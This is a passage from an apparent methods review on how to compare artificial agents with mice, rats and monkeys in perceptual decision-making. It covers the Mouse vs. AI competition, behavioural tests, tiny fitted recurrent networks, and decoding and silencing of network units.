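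Presenting each input twice in a row can distinguish an accumulator from a detector when the agent's only noise comes from the display. An accumulator that sums every input will count each sample twice, which has the same effect as halving its threshold. With the monkeys' approximate parameters, its accuracy at 6.4% coherence falls from 77% to 65%, and its mean decision time falls from 0.44 to 0.24 seconds. A detector gets no new information from the repeat, so its accuracy stays the same and its decision time roughly doubles. If the network infers motion from a stack of frames, the test requires repeating the whole stack, because slowing the video would change the apparent speed of the dots.

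A pause filled with stationary dots tests whether an accumulator leaks. A perfect accumulator resumes from the same total, but one that loses half its total every 0.6 seconds resumes from half after a 0.6-second pause, so evidence from before the pause counts half as much as it did.

The effects of changing the reward are harder to interpret. Earlier work cited in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís et al., 2023) found that rats responded more slowly when errors led to longer timeouts. A frozen network can't adjust like this unless its input includes past rewards or timeouts and it was trained to use them. A fair comparison would either let the agent keep learning or train it beforehand on varying rewards.

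### Unfamiliar conditions in the Mouse vs. AI competition

Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025), in *Mouse vs. AI*, tested mice and agents under visual conditions that the agents had not seen in training. They had five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape of trees, grass and moving shadows. Mice ran on a floating ball in front of screens, and agents received small greyscale images of the same scenes. Competitors could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers tested the agents in both, and under three other visual disturbances that they kept secret.

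The robustness score was the mean of an agent's average success rate and its success rate in its worst condition. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, by the winning team, gives these results:

| Network | Average success | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 81.0% | 51.0% |
| 4 layers | 91.4% | 84.0% |
| 2 layers | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 2 layers, with gating and normalised images | 96.8% | 94.0% |

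The last network won with a score of 95.4%. Expert mice routinely succeeded on more than 70% of trials, and the organisers report that the mice coped well with the disturbances while the baseline agents often failed. The winning network seems to have closed that gap, partly through the simple engineering step of rescaling the images to a standard brightness and contrast, which raised success in the worst condition from 88% to 94%. Robustness in unfamiliar conditions is a harder test than accuracy in familiar ones, but agents can still pass it in ways that have nothing to do with mice.

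The second contest compared the agents' internal activity with recordings from mouse visual cortex. The organisers showed each frozen network what the mice had seen, then fitted a linear formula to predict each neuron's activity from the activity in one layer. Each network's score was the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity for its best layer. The hidden test covered more than 50,000 neurons, and competitors weren't allowed to train on neural data.

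The best network, with 17.8 million parameters, scored 0.1517. The winning team's simple foraging network, with 1.4 million, scored 0.1451 and came 13th. These scores are correlations, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activity. Some of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict, so interpreting the scores requires a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible with such data.

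It is also unclear how much of the score comes from learning to forage. The large network already scored 0.1495 after 80,000 training steps, and 0.1517 after 1.14 million. Scoring an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of it comes from the images and the architecture alone.

### What an error does to the next choice

Subjects that respond identically to the current stimulus can still differ in how past trials affect them. To test for this, the researcher plots how often each subject repeats its previous choice, fitting one curve to trials that follow correct answers and another to trials that follow errors.

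Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, trained ten rats to judge which of two mixed tones was louder. The correct answer repeated with 70% probability in some blocks of 200 trials and 20% in others. The rats learned to expect repetition or alternation, and this expectation grew over five to ten correct trials. After a single error, it had almost no effect on their choices. It returned after the next correct answer, so it hadn't been erased. Shortening the timeout that followed errors made no difference, so the rats hadn't just forgotten during the wait. They were correct on 76% of trials after a correct answer and 72% after an error.

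Ignoring the expectation after an error wastes information. With only two choices, an error on the left means the right side was correct, and in a repeating block the right side has a 70% probability of being correct again on the next trial. Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023) found in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior* that recurrent networks trained on the rats' task learned to use past trials after errors as well as after correct responses, and outperformed the rats.

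Molano-Mazón and colleagues then pretrained networks on a task with more than two choices, where an error reveals much less about the correct answer. Suppose there are four choices, with the same 70% chance that the correct answer repeats and an equal chance of switching to each of the others. After an error, three answers could have been correct, and each has a 30% chance of being correct on the next trial. These networks learned to disregard their expectations after errors, as the rats did. The researchers suggest that rats bring a similar assumption from natural environments, where there are usually many options.

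The match is more informative than most because the pre-training rewarded good performance on another task, not imitation of rats. It shows that an agent can differ from an animal because of its earlier experience, even if both learn and decide similarly, though it doesn't prove that rats acquired the habit this way. Researchers should vary the agent's earlier experience before concluding that its architecture is wrong.

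Researchers can test a network's prediction in animals. The networks in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics in the medial entorhinal cortex* predicted that a different preparatory task would change the strategy mice developed on an odour-timing task. The researchers trained a new group of mice on that preparatory task first and concluded that preparatory training was critical to what the animals learned about the timing task.

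### Comparing how they learn

Two subjects can also reach the same final behaviour by different routes. To compare the routes, researchers plot error rate against decision time for every training session, not just the last.

Masís and colleagues trained rats to tell two objects apart on a screen. Early in training, the rats responded too slowly to maximize their reward rate. A rat that can't yet tell the objects apart is right half the time however long it looks, so it would earn more by guessing immediately. One rat initially lost more than 20% of its possible reward rate by responding slowly. By the end of training, about 15 of the 26 rats were earning more than 99% of the highest reward rate possible for their estimated sensitivity.

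The researchers explained this with a recurrent network that had a built-in accumulator and learned which features of the images to use. Slower responses gave the network more exposure to the stimulus, so it learned faster and could earn more reward over all of training. They report that further experiments with rats confirmed two predictions: that exposure affects learning speed, and that rats adjust their response times to the prospect of learning.

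Esmaily and colleagues' agent became slower with training, while the rats became faster. A comparison of only their final behaviour would miss this difference. The agent's inputs could explain it, because the agent received ready-made evidence and a running total, and so had no perceptual skill to improve by looking longer. An agent that learns from pixels would be a fairer counterpart to the rats, but it would have to be compared with several animals, since individual mice learn the same task in different ways.

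### Small networks fitted to behaviour

The tests so far require the researcher to name the rival strategies in advance. Another approach is to fit a very small recurrent network to the subject's choices and examine the rule it learns. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* did this with networks of as few as one to four units, using data from monkeys, rats, mice and people on six reward-learning tasks.

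After fitting a small network with a single unit to a subject's behaviour, the researcher can plot the unit's next activity against its current activity, with one line for each possible input. On a dot task with discrete samples, a perfect accumulator would give parallel lines with a slope of 1, because each sample changes the total by the same amount whatever the current total. A leak would make the slope less than 1, and a subject with no memory would give flat lines. Fitting the same small network to an agent and to an animal would let the researcher compare their rules directly. The fitted network is only a model of behaviour, so the researcher should first check that the method recovers the right rule from simulated subjects whose strategy is known.

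Fitting networks to errors as well as correct answers can make the fits more informative about the brain. *Setting up for failure* (2026) trained recurrent networks this way, using the responses of people and animals. In a memory task for coloured items, subjects sometimes report the colour of the wrong item. Networks trained to reproduce these swaps also showed a pattern of activity found in macaque recordings, although they weren't trained to match it. Networks trained only to do the task well didn't show this pattern.

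### Reading and altering internal activity

Researchers can look for an accumulator inside an agent by training a decoder on the activity of its units. The decoder should predict the running total of evidence, not just the final choice, because any competent network must represent its choice by the time it answers. At zero coherence, the correlation between the latest sample and the sum of all n independent samples so far is 1/√n. After 16 steps, a decoder trained on a memoryless network could therefore reach a correlation of only 0.25 with the total, while one trained on a perfect accumulator could approach 1.

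Even a perfect correlation between a unit's activity and the total wouldn't show that the network uses the total. A unit that copied the total but sent no output would look like an ideal decision neuron, yet deleting it would change nothing. Similarly, the decoder that tracked changes of mind in Wispinski and colleagues' agents doesn't show that the agents used the signal it read.

A researcher can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't accumulate evidence. One network could keep the difference between rightward and leftward evidence in a single unit, while another keeps the two sums in separate units and answers when their difference is large enough. Their choices and reaction times would be identical on every trial. The first network's unit reaches the same level at every decision for a given side, but neither unit in the second network does, so a researcher looking for the pattern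 seen in LIP would miss the second network's accumulation.

Altering the activity gives stronger evidence. The researcher can silence the units that seem to hold the total, then silence the same number of randomly chosen units for comparison. If the first group holds the total, silencing it should reduce the influence of early evidence in particular. A general rise in errors would only show that the network had been damaged.

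According to the review *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, many LIP neurons stay active while a monkey merely remembers where to look. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) used a drug to silence either LIP or MT while monkeys judged motion. Silencing MT severely impaired the judgments, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect, even though the silenced neurons had shown strong decision-related activity.

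That result doesn't settle whether LIP contributes. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP in one half of monkeys' brains and found clear biases in their choices. The biases faded within a session, and further over repeated sessions, while the neurons were still inactive, apparently because other areas compensated. Together with the stimulation results of Hanks and colleagues, this suggests that LIP can influence the decision but isn't necessary for it.

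A network with frozen weights can't relearn the task after its units are silenced, so a lack of effect is easier to interpret than in a monkey. But the network may hold several copies of its running total of sensory evidence, and silencing one could then have little effect, so researchers should silence groups of units as well as single ones. They also need equally good experimental evidence from the monkey, because a claim that an agent shares the monkey's mechanism can't be more secure than the account of that mechanism in the monkey.

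### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent performs as well as the animal | Accuracy at each difficulty on the same task, with several animals and the whole confidence interval inside a margin chosen beforehand | The agent falls short at some difficulties, or does well only when the researcher leaves out its failed trials |
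| It shows the same behavioural signatures | Signatures listed beforehand, with sizes inside the between-animal range, including at least one that good performance doesn't require | The direction matches but the size doesn't, or a random agent scores as well |
| It uses the same strategy | In both agent and animal, correct predictions on a test where named rivals predict something else, such as opposing pulses or computer-timed displays | One model fits the agent and a different one fits the animal |
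| It has the same mechanism | The evidence for a shared strategy, plus corresponding internal activity in both, and changes to that activity that alter choices and times as its supposed role predicts | Silencing the supposed accumulator, including any duplicates, leaves the agent's decisions unchanged |
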